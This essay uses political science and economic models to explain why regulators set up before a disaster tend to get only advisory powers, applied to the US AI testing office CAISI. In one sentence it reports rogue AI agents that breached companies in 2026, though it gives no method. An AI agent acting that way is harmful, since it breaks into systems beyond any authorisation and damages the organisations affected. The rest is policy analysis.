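# Why Regulators Created Before a Disaster Tend to Get Advisory Powers, and What This Means for Frontier AI

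## Advisory and binding powers, and agencies created before a disaster

A regulator's legal powers can range from publishing advice to taking a product off the market. When legislators create a regulator before any disaster has happened, they often give it powers that are mostly advisory. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for abilities that could endanger national security, such as hacking or help with chemical weapons. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official description of the office under the longer name it took in 2026, gives it the job of making "voluntary agreements" with developers. Its listed duties don't include any power to hold back a model if the developer refuses. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does have that power over medicines,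 because Section 505(a) of the drug law, as it stands in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717, Approved June 25, 1938 (52 Stat. 1040)*, forbids anyone to put a new drug on the interstate market unless an approval is in effect.

The FDA gained that power only after a disaster. According to the agency's own history, FDA's *Part II*, the bill that granted it took five years to get through Congress. The bill was still pending in 1937, when a Tennessee company began selling Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug meant to appeal to children. Nobody had tested the product, and the solvent was a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The outcry led Congress to add to the bill and pass it, and from June 1938 a manufacturer had to prove to the FDA that a drug was safe before selling it.

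No comparable event prompted the creation of CAISI. That may explain why the two agencies have different powers, but it is hard to tell from this comparison because they also differ in age, in industry and in many other ways.

### A ladder of powers

Advisory powers are powers to study, to publish, to recommend, and to test products whose makers agree. An agency with only these cannot compel anyone. Binding powers have the law behind them: the agency can demand information, make rules, license, penalize or stop an activity. Arranged roughly from weakest to strongest, with an American agency for each, they look like this:

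1. Study and recommendation. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, determines their probable cause and sends recommendations to companies and other agencies. It has no official enforcement or regulatory powers, as vLex's *National Transportation Safety Board* notes, and the trade magazine Progressive Railroading reminded its readers after the train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, that the railroad and its regulators were free to ignore whatever the board recommended.
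2. Voluntary testing. CAISI tests the models of developers that have signed an agreement. In May 2026, as Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported, the Commerce Department announced renegotiated agreements with those three companies, which allow testing in classified facilities before release.
3. Compulsory disclosure. The Securities and Exchange Commission makes companies whose shares trade on public exchanges publish audited accounts. It does not rule on whether the business is a sound one.
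4. Rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and prescribes national safety standards, an arrangement that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts with the testing of AI models.
5. Licences. The Coast Guard issues certificates to mariners and can deny, suspend or revoke them.
6. Penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposes civil penalties, meaning fines that need no criminal conviction. The transport regulations in GPO (2014), the government printer's edition, give people on the receiving end an appeal to the NTSB.
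7. Stop orders. The FDA can withdraw its approval of a drug already on sale, after giving notice and the chance of a hearing, as a federal court explained in an opinion on the case-law site Leagle. The 1938 act also let the agency seek injunctions, which are court orders to cease.

When regulatory powers are ranked by strength, the binding ones start with compulsory disclosure, just above voluntary testing, which is advisory. The ranking of binding powers is only approximate, because a large company may mind a small fine less than having to publish something embarrassing, and a rule with no penalty is close to a recommendation.

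Most agencies hold several of these powers at once. The FDA inspects factories, approves products and enforces a list of prohibited acts. The list, published by GovInfo, begins with the sale of adulterated or misbranded goods. The NTSB is harder to classify because it can compel evidence but only recommend changes. Under section 1113 of the transport code, in OpenJurist's *TITLE 49*, it can subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country. A proposal for an AI agency could combine binding and advisory powers in the same way, and calling that agency simply "advisory" would leave out its binding power to investigate.

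### Money, leadership and location

Legal powers matter little if an agency cannot use them, and CAISI has trouble using even its modest ones. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Its director lost the job within days of starting in April. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Officials there were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office. None of these changes altered the center's formal powers, but critics of the new reporting arrangement fear that the White House will soften or bury findings the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and more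 money.

In *Structuring Regulators*, Carrigan and Poole (2015) reviewed the research on regulatory independence and listed the formal devices that protect a regulator from politicians: a rule that they may dismiss its head only for good cause, a board in place of a single director, fixed terms, a balance of parties on the board, and income from fees in place of an annual appropriation. Removal protection is the device people most associate with independence, but many scholars regard fee income as more important, because politicians can influence an agency whose budget they vote on. Independence also makes a regulator less accountable to voters, and it may leave the regulator more exposed to capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Carrigan and Poole found little empirical evidence on whether fee income in particular makes capture more likely.

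An agency can also decline to use powers that others believe it has. *Designing Agencies* (Gersen, 2011) gives two examples. The Environmental Protection Agency argued, in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2007, that it had no authority to regulate greenhouse gases, and the FDA maintained for many years that it had no authority over tobacco. Giving an agency binding powers by statute therefore does not guarantee that it will use them.

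Advisory bodies can also be influential, and the NTSB is the best-known example. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), recipients have carried out 82 percent of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. That rate is high for a body that cannot fine anyone, even though it somewhat overstates the board's influence by leaving out open recommendations and counting any recipients who would have acted anyway.

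Several features of the board's design probably help. Its members serve five-year terms and need Senate confirmation. Congress moved the board out of the Transportation Department in 1974, reasoning that an investigator must be independent of the agencies whose failures it may uncover. The board used this independence in its report on the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024, blaming Boeing for the missing bolts and also naming the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing cause. The board also sends many of its recommendations to agencies with binding powers. After an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people, the board issued urgent recommendations in March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately.

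The NTSB example also suggests a limit on the comparison with AI. The NTSB makes its recommendations after a crash, when the public is already paying attention and investigators can examine the wreckage. An agency set up before any accident has to argue from tests and forecasts, and may have much less influence with the same formal powers.

### Before a disaster

An anticipatory agency is one that a government creates before the harm it is meant to prevent has occurred on a scale that mobilizes the public. The same idea applies to new powers for an existing agency, such as those proposed for the FDA in the drug bill of the 1930s. Because the definition depends on scale and public reaction, it covers three situations that are easy to confuse.

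Agencies sometimes work on harms that have not happened yet. Part of CAISI's work, for example, is evaluating whether AI models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, to find out before anybody tries. In such cases, supporters of a strong agency have no victims to cite. Opponents can reply that the danger is speculative, and they may be right, since some feared harms never happen. There is also a good-faith reason for caution, because nobody may know yet what a good rule would require.

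In other cases the harm is well documented but does not draw enough attention. This was true of American medicines before 1937. FDA officials put together an exhibit of products that the existing law allowed, which a reporter named the American Chamber of Horrors. It included Banbar, a worthless treatment for diabetes; Lash-Lure, an eyelash dye that injured a number of women's eyes and permanently blinded at least one of them; and Radithor, a tonic containing radium that killed its users slowly. Journalists and consumer groups campaigned for a bill to strengthen the law. But the injuries came one at a time, in different places and from different products, and Congress let the bill wait even though the FDA had the evidence on display.

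A focusing event broke the delay. This is a sudden and visible harm or near miss that draws public and political attention to a problem. Birkland writes in *After Disaster*, a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, that such disasters make citizens and policymakers pay more attention to a problem and often press for solutions. A near miss can have some of the same effect. Nobody died in the Alaska Airlines accident, but the board judges that it endangered all 177 people on board, and it led to 19 new safety recommendations.

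Attention can therefore rise without a disaster, as it did with AI in 2026. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a framework for voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities, weeks after rogue AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) had breached companies. A month later, the administration had still not made the framework public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That September, President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. ABC News reported that by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The executive branch did restrict particular models that year, by means other than CAISI's agreements.

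The absence of a disaster could explain weak powers in more than one way. Legislators may need public attention before they pass binding powers, in which case the alarm over AI in 2026 should have made such powers noticeably easier to pass. Alarm alone will not be enough if they also need identifiable victims and a clear cause, as with the elixir. The drug case cannot separate these explanations because attention and victims arrived together. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, offers a chance to distinguish between them.

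### Three explanations

Political science has three main accounts of why a proposed regulator comes out weak, and they are answers to different questions.

In James Q. Wilson's account, when a policy would cost a few companies a great deal and benefit millions of people a little, the companies organize and most of the people who would benefit do not. This imbalance matters more because American lawmaking has many veto points, stages such as a committee, a filibuster or a presidential signature, and opponents can stop a bill at any one of them.

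Delegation theory tries to explain when a legislature will give an agency the power to decide and when it will only ask for advice. According to Gersen's survey of this work, agencies generally know more than legislators and often have different aims. Legislators give an agency more discretion as its knowledge advantage grows and less as its aims diverge from theirs. At first glance, this makes the weakness of agencies created before a disaster more puzzling, because legislators know least about new technologies.

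Terry Moe describes what happens when opponents of an agency fail to block it. They help write the law that creates it, and they have a strong incentive to ask for a design that will not work well. They may even want a federal agency if its statute preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject, because a weak national regulator could then replace several stronger state ones.

The accounts are compatible, and a single bill can illustrate all of them, but they differ on what would change the result. More public attention would most directly affect Wilson's imbalance. It would do less to reduce a legislature's distrust of the agency, and it might barely reduce opponents' influence over the bill's details.

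According to an archived version of the FDA history, 1938 was "neither the first nor the last time" that Congress sent a president a public health bill only after a therapeutic disaster. This is good evidence that the sequence recurs in American drug law, but weaker evidence for the general claim that regulators created before a disaster tend to get advisory powers. A list of laws that followed disasters leaves out the disasters that produced no law and the agencies that gained binding powers without one. Because the claim describes a tendency, refuting it would take many strong regulators created without a disaster, not just one, or a finding that agencies created after disasters are advisory just as often.

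## Why the few who pay are better organized than the many who benefit

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who expects to bear the costs and who expects to benefit. Costs and benefits may each fall on a small group, such as one industry, or be spread thinly across almost everyone. Wilson argued that each of the four combinations produces its own kind of politics. He introduced the scheme in *Political Organizations* (1973) and used it again in *Bureaucracy* (1989). In between, he edited a book about nine regulatory programs. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he had sent students to study the agencies because he thought economists' theories about them, particularly the theory of capture, were misguided, and he developed the scheme further in the book's conclusion.

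| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics (workplace safety) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing tax loopholes) |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics (sugar subsidies) | Majoritarian politics (the creation of Social Security) |

American sugar subsidies raise the price slightly for every shopper and bring large sums to a tiny number of growers. The growers fight hard to keep them, according to the textbook chapter *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, and shoppers mostly don't notice. Both sides are organized on workplace safety, because unions want safer plants and employers don't want to pay for them. In the early 1930s neither the supporters nor the opponents of a government pension had organized very well, so the chapter tentatively classes the creation of Social Security as majoritarian politics. A teaching handout,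 *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, gives the example of closing a tax loophole. The people who lose the loophole know exactly what it was worth to them, while the gain to any other taxpayer is tiny.

At first glance, a law that makes companies prove a drug or an AI model is safe before release is also an example of what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics. He named it after the policy entrepreneur, a politician, official or campaigner who organizes support for a policy on behalf of people who are not organized. The companies usually win if nobody takes on this role.

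### Why numbers don't help

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argued that self-interested people who have a common interest won't necessarily act on it. Social scientists used to assume they would. Olson's argument may help explain how a handful of companies can beat 100 million people who can vote.

Olson's argument concerns benefits, such as cleaner air, that reach everyone in a group whether or not they helped to obtain them. In a large group, one member's contribution to a campaign for cleaner air is too small to affect the outcome, and if the campaign succeeds anyway, the air will be just as clean for people who gave nothing. So a self-interested member keeps the money. Everyone else can reason the same way, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Olson compared this to inflation, which the public could halt by spending less, though nobody expects an individual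 shopper to cut back for that reason.

Suppose a safety law would cost five firms $200 million each and be worth $20 each to 100 million people. The country as a whole would gain, since the benefits total $2 billion and the costs $1 billion. Suppose also that a $5 million lobbying campaign would raise or lower the law's chance of passing by ten percentage points.

Cutting the chance of a $200 million loss by ten percentage points is worth $20 million to one firm, so the firm could pay for the whole $5 million campaign alone and still come out $15 million ahead. A member of the public who paid for the rival campaign alone would spend $5 million for an expected gain of $2. If 100 million people split the cost, each would pay only five cents, but that would fund only a hundred-millionth of the campaign. If the effect is proportional to the spending, each contribution changes the probability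 by one in a billion, which is worth two millionths of a cent to the person who paid.

The firms have a milder version of the same problem. Four fifths of the benefit of a firm's lobbying goes to its competitors, so each firm spends less than would be best for the industry as a whole, though the industry still ends up with a lobbyist. Olson expected small groups to fall short in this way, with the largest members paying more than their share.

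Olson's evidence was mostly about who had organized. In an index of groups that filed reports under the lobbying laws of the 1940s, 825 of 1,247 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. These figures don't measure how often the groups succeeded, so they support the claim about organizing better than the claim about power. Olson also didn't think business always dominates, because business as a whole is a large group with the same trouble organizing as any other. Its general associations had no more power than the main labor federation or the doctors' association. An industry's advantage is greatest on narrow questions that matter mainly to that industry. A law aimed at the few companies that develop frontier AI is such a question, and those companies do spend money on lobbying.

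Large groups can organize if they offer members something that outsiders can't have. In Olson's account, the American Medical Association attracted doctors with help in malpractice suits and with journals they needed for their work, and its political power was a by-product. He admitted that the theory was not much use for explaining philanthropic or religious lobbies. He also allowed that if people believe acting together could bring an incalculably large benefit, contributing might be worthwhile even if it made that benefit only minutely more likely. Olson was thinking of utopian movements, and he doubted that this was the best way to explain them, but the same reasoning would apply to someone trying to prevent the end of civilization.

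### How the unorganized sometimes win

People who won't give money will often vote. Olson thought this was because voting takes so little effort that most people don't consider whether it's worth it. Politicians therefore have to consider what voters would think about an issue if someone drew their attention to it.

In Wilson's account, a skilled policy entrepreneur exposes a scandal or seizes on a crisis, puts the industry on the defensive, and ties the bill to values hardly anyone opposes, such as health or clean air. Allies outside the contest also matter, especially reporters and congressional staff. In *The dead hand of regulation*, Wilson (1971) credited the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader with making obscure regulatory commissions a public issue, though he disliked the inference that bad regulation must be the work of bad people.

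*Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics*, Melnick's 1998 essay on environmental law, draws on Wilson and describes how Nader labeled votes in Congress as for or against consumers, without trying to organize consumers themselves. The press spread the labels, and challengers used them against incumbents. After Nader had roused the public a few times, the threat of doing so again was often enough. Environmental groups copied the method by publishing a "Dirty Dozen" of the legislators with the worst records.

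Competition between the parties can partly make up for the public's lack of organization. Senator Edmund Muskie, the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination, had taken up air pollution before it was a popular cause. President Nixon tried to get ahead of him by proposing binding national air standards. Muskie and his staff responded with a stricter bill, which required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars and became the Clean Air Act of 1970. Melnick thinks that changes in Congress, the courts, the press and the parties mattered as much as the reformers' skill, so an equally skilled campaigner might do worse in another period.

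He also quotes an environmental group's lawyer, who said the group won when the media paid attention and lost when the issues were highly technical or the decision happened in a back room.

That is discouraging for anyone who wants an agency before a disaster. If each person in the invented example instead had a one-in-ten chance of being saved by the law from a $200 loss some years from now, the expected benefit would still be $20 before any discount for the delay. But the politics would be harder, because nobody would know whether they were one of the people the law would save. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* makes this point about the future victims of gun violence, who can't organize because they don't yet know who they are. There is also no scandal to expose, and a politician who prevents a harm may get no credit, since voters see nothing happen. Meanwhile, the firms' costs begin as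 soon as the law takes effect.

Opponents can use the uncertainty to delay action. The chapter advises opponents facing an aroused public to delay and to insist on "more study" until attention fades, and a body whose job is to study the problem meets that demand.

Governments may act even when the benefits are uncertain and distant, if no industry has to pay. The chapter, written around 2015, gives asteroid defense as an example of a problem that nobody had organized for or against. NASA opened an asteroid defense office in 2016 and deliberately knocked a small asteroid off course in 2022. This is only one case, and it involved spending money rather than regulating anyone, but it suggests that concentrated costs are a large part of what blocks action in the harder cases.

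### Regulation that companies want

The economist George Stigler used much the same reasoning about organization to explain why regulation exists. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* describes how his 1971 article treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and industries buy. Only the state can legally force people to do things, and companies want to benefit from that power. They can ask for subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that handicap rival products, or fixed prices. In return they offer campaign money and jobs, while most voters have little reason to learn about these exchanges.

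Stigler's own evidence was thin. He found that states with shorter railroad hauls set stricter weight limits on trucks, and took this as a sign that railroads were using the law against competitors. A critic later pointed out that states with long hauls may have fewer people, which makes heavy trucks less dangerous. Stigler also called his results on occupational licensing "not robust".

Sam Peltzman, another economist, extended the theory in 1976 by letting consumers push back. His regulator wants political support, M, which falls as the price p rises and grows with the industry's profit π. The regulator raises the price until the support lost among consumers just equals the support gained from the industry:

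−∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp)

Both terms for support in this equation are positive, so dπ/dp must be positive too. Profit is still rising with price at the price the regulator sets, so the industry gets less than the monopoly price it would like best, and consumers get something even though they are badly organized.

The theories have different implications for a new safety agency. In Stigler's theory, companies want a regulator with binding powers if they can use those powers against competitors, and they have little use for an agency that only publishes advice. Companies in Wilson's entrepreneurial cell want no binding powers at all. Peltzman would expect a compromise that shifts with the pressure from each side. Events soon cast doubt on Stigler's theory. Congress had been passing environmental and consumer laws over industry's objections, and in the late 1970s the government began to deregulate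 airlines and trucking, removing the barriers to competition that he thought companies sought from regulation. Even Peltzman (1981), in *Current Developments in the Economics of Regulation*, thought that research might soon outgrow the recent theory.

Wilson didn't offer a single theory to replace Stigler's. According to *Models of Regulation* (DeLong 1982), a review of the 1980 book, Wilson thought one explanation for all regulation would be about as useful as one explanation for all disease. Stigler's theory fits sugar subsidies well but mostly doesn't fit the Clean Air Act.

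### Choosing the cell before the vote

Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* points out that Wilson's categories depend on perceived costs and benefits. This is realistic, since people act on what they believe, but it makes the scheme easy to fit to events afterwards. An analyst can say that a safety bill passed because the public had come to see the benefits as large, or that it failed because the public had not.

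Careful writers can classify the same policy differently. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* lists environmental protection under interest-group politics because both sides now have strong organizations, while Melnick explains much of the same legislation as entrepreneurial politics. The chapter avoids some of the difficulty because it sorts policies by which side has organized, on the ground that politics itself shapes who pays and who gains. Organization is easier to observe, but sorting by it gives up part of the explanation, since Wilson's version is meant to help predict who will organize.

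DeLong passes on an objection from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, that seems to me more serious for new technology. Often nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit, so both sides have a reason to argue about it. If opponents of an AI law can persuade voters that it would deprive everyone of better medicine or cheaper services, the law no longer fits the entrepreneurial cell, where a few bear the costs and many benefit. To test Wilson's scheme fairly, we would have to assign a law to its cell before the vote, based on what people were saying at the time.

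Companies within an industry also want different things. Melnick cites Robert Leone, who observed that a rule tends to raise prices equally for every producer but raises their costs unequally. Suppose a rule pushes up the price of a product by $10. A firm whose costs rise by $6 makes $4 more on each sale, and a firm whose costs rise by $14 makes $4 less. American makers of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer came to support an international treaty against them once they saw that they could profit from it. Large firms may cope better with paperwork than small ones, and firms that operate in many states may prefer one national rule to fifty state rules.

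Bruce Yandle called the resulting alliances "Baptists and bootleggers", after the two groups that gain when the law closes bars on Sundays. Melnick warns against overstating the bootleggers' role. They rarely start the campaign and can't sustain it alone, and companies often don't know who gains until the rules have been in force for some time. The objection is therefore weaker for an agency created before a disaster, because the companies that would eventually benefit may not know it yet.

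The most direct challenge to Olson is that large, scattered groups win more often than his argument suggests. *Strength in Numbers* (Trumbull, 2012) uses case studies from several countries to argue that these groups' main problem is legitimacy, not organization. They have to convince legislators that their aims deserve more weight than the industry's. They do this through coalitions of activists, regulators and some companies, united by a claim to serve the public interest, such as by protecting people from harm or widening access to goods. Trumbull's examples include American drug policy and European farm policy, where industry had less influence than most people think.

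Wilson's scheme allows for such victories under the name "entrepreneurial politics", which was unexpectedly strong in the United States from 1966 to 1994. Wilson also explained why people join groups when, by Olson's reasoning, they should leave the work to others. Some join for the company, and some because they care about the goal. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, grew from 180,000 members in 1980 to about 553,000 a decade later. Foundations paid for several of the early environmental law groups, and this kind of funding solves the problem of the five cents because one donor pays the whole $5 million.

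Trumbull's cases show that unorganized groups can win, but case studies can't establish how often they do. Nobody seems to have good figures for Wilson's four cells either. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* ranks client politics as the most likely to produce a law and entrepreneurial politics as far less likely, but this ranking is a judgment offered without data. The chapter also reports a study by Paul Burstein, who drew a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989 and 1990 and found that most of them failed. The failure of one AI bill is therefore weak evidence that organized opponents defeated it.

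### Passing a law and designing an agency

Wilson's scheme is more useful for predicting whether a law will pass than what it will contain. DeLong describes the four distributions of costs and benefits as producing different regulatory structures, but knowing that a bill belongs to entrepreneurial politics isn't enough to tell whether the new agency will be able to license products or only write reports. The two obvious outcomes are that the companies block the bill or that an entrepreneur beats them and gets a strict law, as Muskie did, but an advisory agency is a third.

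Suppose that legislators drop the binding rules from the invented safety law and leave only a voluntary testing office, which would cost each firm $1 million in staff time. Lowering the bill's chance of passing by ten percentage points is now worth $100,000 to a firm, but the campaign still costs $5 million. No firm will pay for the campaign, so the advisory version can pass. Firms may even welcome it if they think it will make binding rules seem less urgent.

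Companies that expect to lose can also bargain over the agency's design. Melnick notes that in 1887 the railroads preferred a slow, court-like commission over a more energetic executive agency. But lobbying can't fully explain advisory powers, because legislators have their own reasons for keeping decisions for themselves.

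## When a legislature delegates a decision and when it asks only for advice

A legislature that has to set a safety standard usually knows less about the subject than the officials it could hire. It can let those officials set the standard, which will then reflect everything they know, along with their opinions about how strict to be. Or it can ask them for a report and set the standard itself. Legislators can ignore a report, but officials who want a stricter standard than the legislators do have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because they know the report will influence the decision. Legislators who expect this will discount the report, and some of what the officials know will go unused.

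An agency's policy bias is the gap between what it would choose and what the legislature would choose if both knew the same facts. An agency can have this bias and still act in good faith. A toxicologist who has spent a career on poisonings, for example, may care more about them than a legislator who also hears from factory workers does.

### What Congress hands over

*The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) compares Congress to a firm that can make a part or buy it. Congress can write the details of a policy in committee, which takes time and expertise and tempts members to trade votes for local favors. Or it can leave the details to an agency and risk an outcome its members dislike. Epstein and O'Halloran expect members to choose the mix that most improves their chances of reelection. One implication, known as the ally principle, is that legislators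 will delegate more to officials who share their aims.

Members of Congress like to control tax policy themselves because they can aim a tax break at a particular company or industry. Of the 136 major provisions in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, only three gave substantive authority to the executive branch. Airline safety is very different because legislators get little credit for safe flights and a lot of blame for crashes, Congress and the president want much the same thing, and failures are easy to see. Epstein and O'Halloran think Congress would prefer to delegate airline safety even if its members had unlimited time.

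Epstein and O'Halloran also note that airlines are well organized and passengers are not. Wilson's scheme would therefore put airline safety in the entrepreneurial category, where industry usually wins unless somebody rouses the public, while Epstein and O'Halloran predict an agency with real discretion. The FAA can fine airlines, which fits their prediction better, though a single agency can't show which view is right.

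Epstein and O'Halloran's broader test used 257 major laws that Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of major provisions that gave discretion to the executive, then reduced it for procedural limits such as required hearings or reports. The average score was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 25 of the laws delegated nothing. Discretion was about four percentage points lower when one party held the presidency and the other controlled Congress, which is consistent with the ally principle. Congress also delegated more on complex subjects, which they identified mainly by how many hearings the responsible committees held.

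This is evidence that legislators care who will use the powers they grant, but it isn't a direct test of why some regulators can only advise. The index doesn't separate regulation from spending. For example, one of the highest scores, 0.93, belongs to a 1965 law on health research facilities. The sample also contains only laws that passed, so it leaves out any bill that failed because it would have created a strong agency. Still, the finding on complexity casts some doubt on the idea that new technologies get weak regulators because legislators don't understand them.

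### What advice loses

Economists have a standard way to compare delegation with advice. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a biased expert can't credibly tell a decision-maker the exact truth, only which of several ranges it falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired some errors in the proof in a corrigendum, but the theorem was right. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared this kind of advice with handing the decision to the expert. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, gives a simple version with numbers. Ottaviani had in mind financial advisers who earn commissions, but the same mathematics applies to an agency.

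Let x be the best policy for the legislature, on a scale from 0 (no restrictions) to 1 (the strictest rule anyone would consider). The legislature knows only that every value of x is equally likely. The agency knows x but prefers x + b, where b is its policy bias. The legislature's loss from a policy a is (a − x)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss.

A legislature that decides without information does best to choose 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it delegates, the agency chooses x + b, and the loss is always b².

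An agency that can only give advice has a reason to exaggerate. Suppose b is 0.1 and the legislature believes whatever the agency reports. When x is 0.3, the agency wants a policy of 0.4, so it reports 0.4. The legislators can work this out, so they stop believing exact reports. A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the agency says only "low" when x is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislature then picks the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". When x is 0.3, the agency wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both policies, so it has no preference between them. It prefers 0.15 for any lower x and 0.65 for any higher x, so it reports truthfully and the legislature can believe it.

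"High" has to cover more than twice as much of the scale as "low" because the agency is tempted to say "high" too often. So when x is 1, the legislature chooses 0.65 and misses by 0.35. If it had delegated the decision, it would have missed by 0.1.

In general, if the agency can credibly send N different messages, the average loss from advice is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

where N must satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. The part without b is what the legislature would lose if the N ranges were equally wide, and the rest is the extra loss because they aren't. With b at 0.1, three messages would require 1.2 to be less than 1, so two is the most the agency can manage.

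| Policy bias b | Messages N | Loss from delegation | Loss from advice | Loss from deciding uninformed | Loss from delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.083 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.083 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.054 |

At a bias of 0.3, the agency has only one credible message, so the legislature learns nothing from its advice. The legislature then does slightly better by deciding alone than by delegating without limits. But Ottaviani shows that delegation beats advice in this model whenever the advice conveys any information. Delegation also beats deciding uninformed at biases from 0.25 to about 0.289, where advice is worthless.

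Dessein reached a similar conclusion under more general assumptions, finding that delegation is better unless the conflict of aims is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. Suppose the legislature is twice as unsure, so that x could be anywhere from 0 to 2, and the agency's bias is still 0.3. The expected loss is now 0.333 if the legislature decides uninformed and 0.173 if it takes advice, but still 0.090 if it delegates. Delegation is now clearly the best option, though it wasn't before. On these assumptions, legislators should delegate most readily on the subjects they understand least, such as new technologies.

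Legislatures can also limit what they delegate. In the last column of the table, the legislature lets the agency choose any policy up to 1 − b and forbids anything stricter. This column uses a result of the economist Bengt Holmström, which Ottaviani applies to this example. Capped delegation beats advice at every bias below 0.5. Real laws contain similar limits, such as a statute Epstein and O'Halloran cite that lets officials set farm price supports anywhere between 60 and 90 percent of a benchmark. Keeping a veto over the agency's choices is less useful, and Dessein found that it usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

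If anything, the model overstates how well advice works, because it assumes that the legislature acts at once on whatever it learns. A real legislature may agree with the advice and still fail to get a bill past a committee. But the gap between delegation and advice depends on the decision being a matter of degree. If the only question is whether to approve a single product, and the legislature would always follow the agency's recommendation, the two lead to the same result.

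So a legislature's interest in good policy doesn't explain why it would create an agency that can only advise. The reason must be something the model leaves out.

### Putting a price on binding powers

One candidate is political cost. The following extension is not part of the published models. Let s be the weight that legislators put on getting the policy right, and let k be the political cost to them of granting binding powers: donations they lose, opponents they will face at the next election, and the time it takes to push a bill through a resisting Senate. The legislature now delegates only if the improvement in policy, multiplied by s, is greater than k. At a bias of 0.1 the improvement is the difference between 0.031 and 0.010, which is exactly 1/48, so the condition is

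s/48 > k

Suppose s is 48 and k is 1.5. The improvement is worth 1 to the legislators, but they would lose 1.5 by delegating, so they settle for an advisory agency. If a disaster doubles s, the improvement is worth 2 and they delegate. They would also delegate if s stayed the same but public anger made it embarrassing to side with the industry, reducing k to 0.5. After a bad enough disaster, k might even be negative, because legislators would gain votes by being seen to grant the powers. Organized opposition raises k, and since a few large companies can organize more easily than the public, k will often be high before a disaster.

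The condition is the same for every bias from 1/12 to 1/4, because over that range a larger bias makes advice and delegation worse by equal amounts. Below 1/12, the benefit of delegating shrinks as the bias falls. It is about s/75 at a bias of 0.05, and with no bias the agency would tell the legislature the whole truth, so delegating would have no benefit. This partly reverses the ally principle. Legislators who fully trust an agency can ask for its advice, follow it, and avoid the fight over its powers, provided they can act on the advice when it comes.

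Nobody has measured k, so the extension is as easy to fit to events afterwards as Wilson's scheme. To test it, we would need signs of opposition that don't depend on the outcome, such as lobbying spending before the vote or a record of which amendments the companies asked for. We would also have to rule out explanations that involve no company lobbying.

### Evidence that legislators can check

In the standard model, nobody can check what an agency says. Suppose instead that the agency can prove what it finds, so that it can stay silent but can't fake a result. Officials who want strict rules will then show their evidence whenever the danger is at its highest possible level. Legislators who know that the officials have investigated will therefore take silence to mean that the danger is lower. This gives officials a reason to show evidence of the next-highest level too, and the same reasoning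 applies at each lower level, so the legislature learns everything the agency has found. The legislature then loses nothing by relying on advice, while it still loses b² by delegating, so it should prefer an advisory agency even if no company objects to a stronger one.

This is the most serious alternative to the lobbying explanation, and it fits the NTSB quite well. The board could point to the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines jet, and others could verify that they were missing. It fits an anticipatory agency less well, because forecasts are harder to check than physical evidence. Testers can show that an AI model can break into a computer, but not how likely someone is to use it to cause a catastrophe. If checkable evidence were the main reason legislatures grant advisory powers, they should grant them more often after accidents than before.

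The agency's access to information is another test. Legislators who wanted good advice would make sure the agency could get the facts, as Congress did when it gave the NTSB the power to subpoena evidence. Companies that feared regulation would try to keep that power out of the bill. So the evidence explanation is more plausible when an agency can compel evidence but can't act on it, and less plausible when the agency, like CAISI, sees only what companies agree to show it. Limited access doesn't prove industry opposition, though, since legislators may have paid little attention to the question.

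Advice can also carry more information if some of the audience is gullible. Ottaviani considered an adviser who can't tell which listeners will take a report literally. The adviser exaggerates by a predictable amount, so careful listeners can subtract it and learn the exact truth. Gullible listeners do badly because they believe the exaggeration. An agency whose reports go to both legislative staff and the general public might be in this position. If half the audience is gullible and the bias is 0.1, the average loss is 0.020, which is less than the 0.031 from ordinary advice but twice the loss from delegation.

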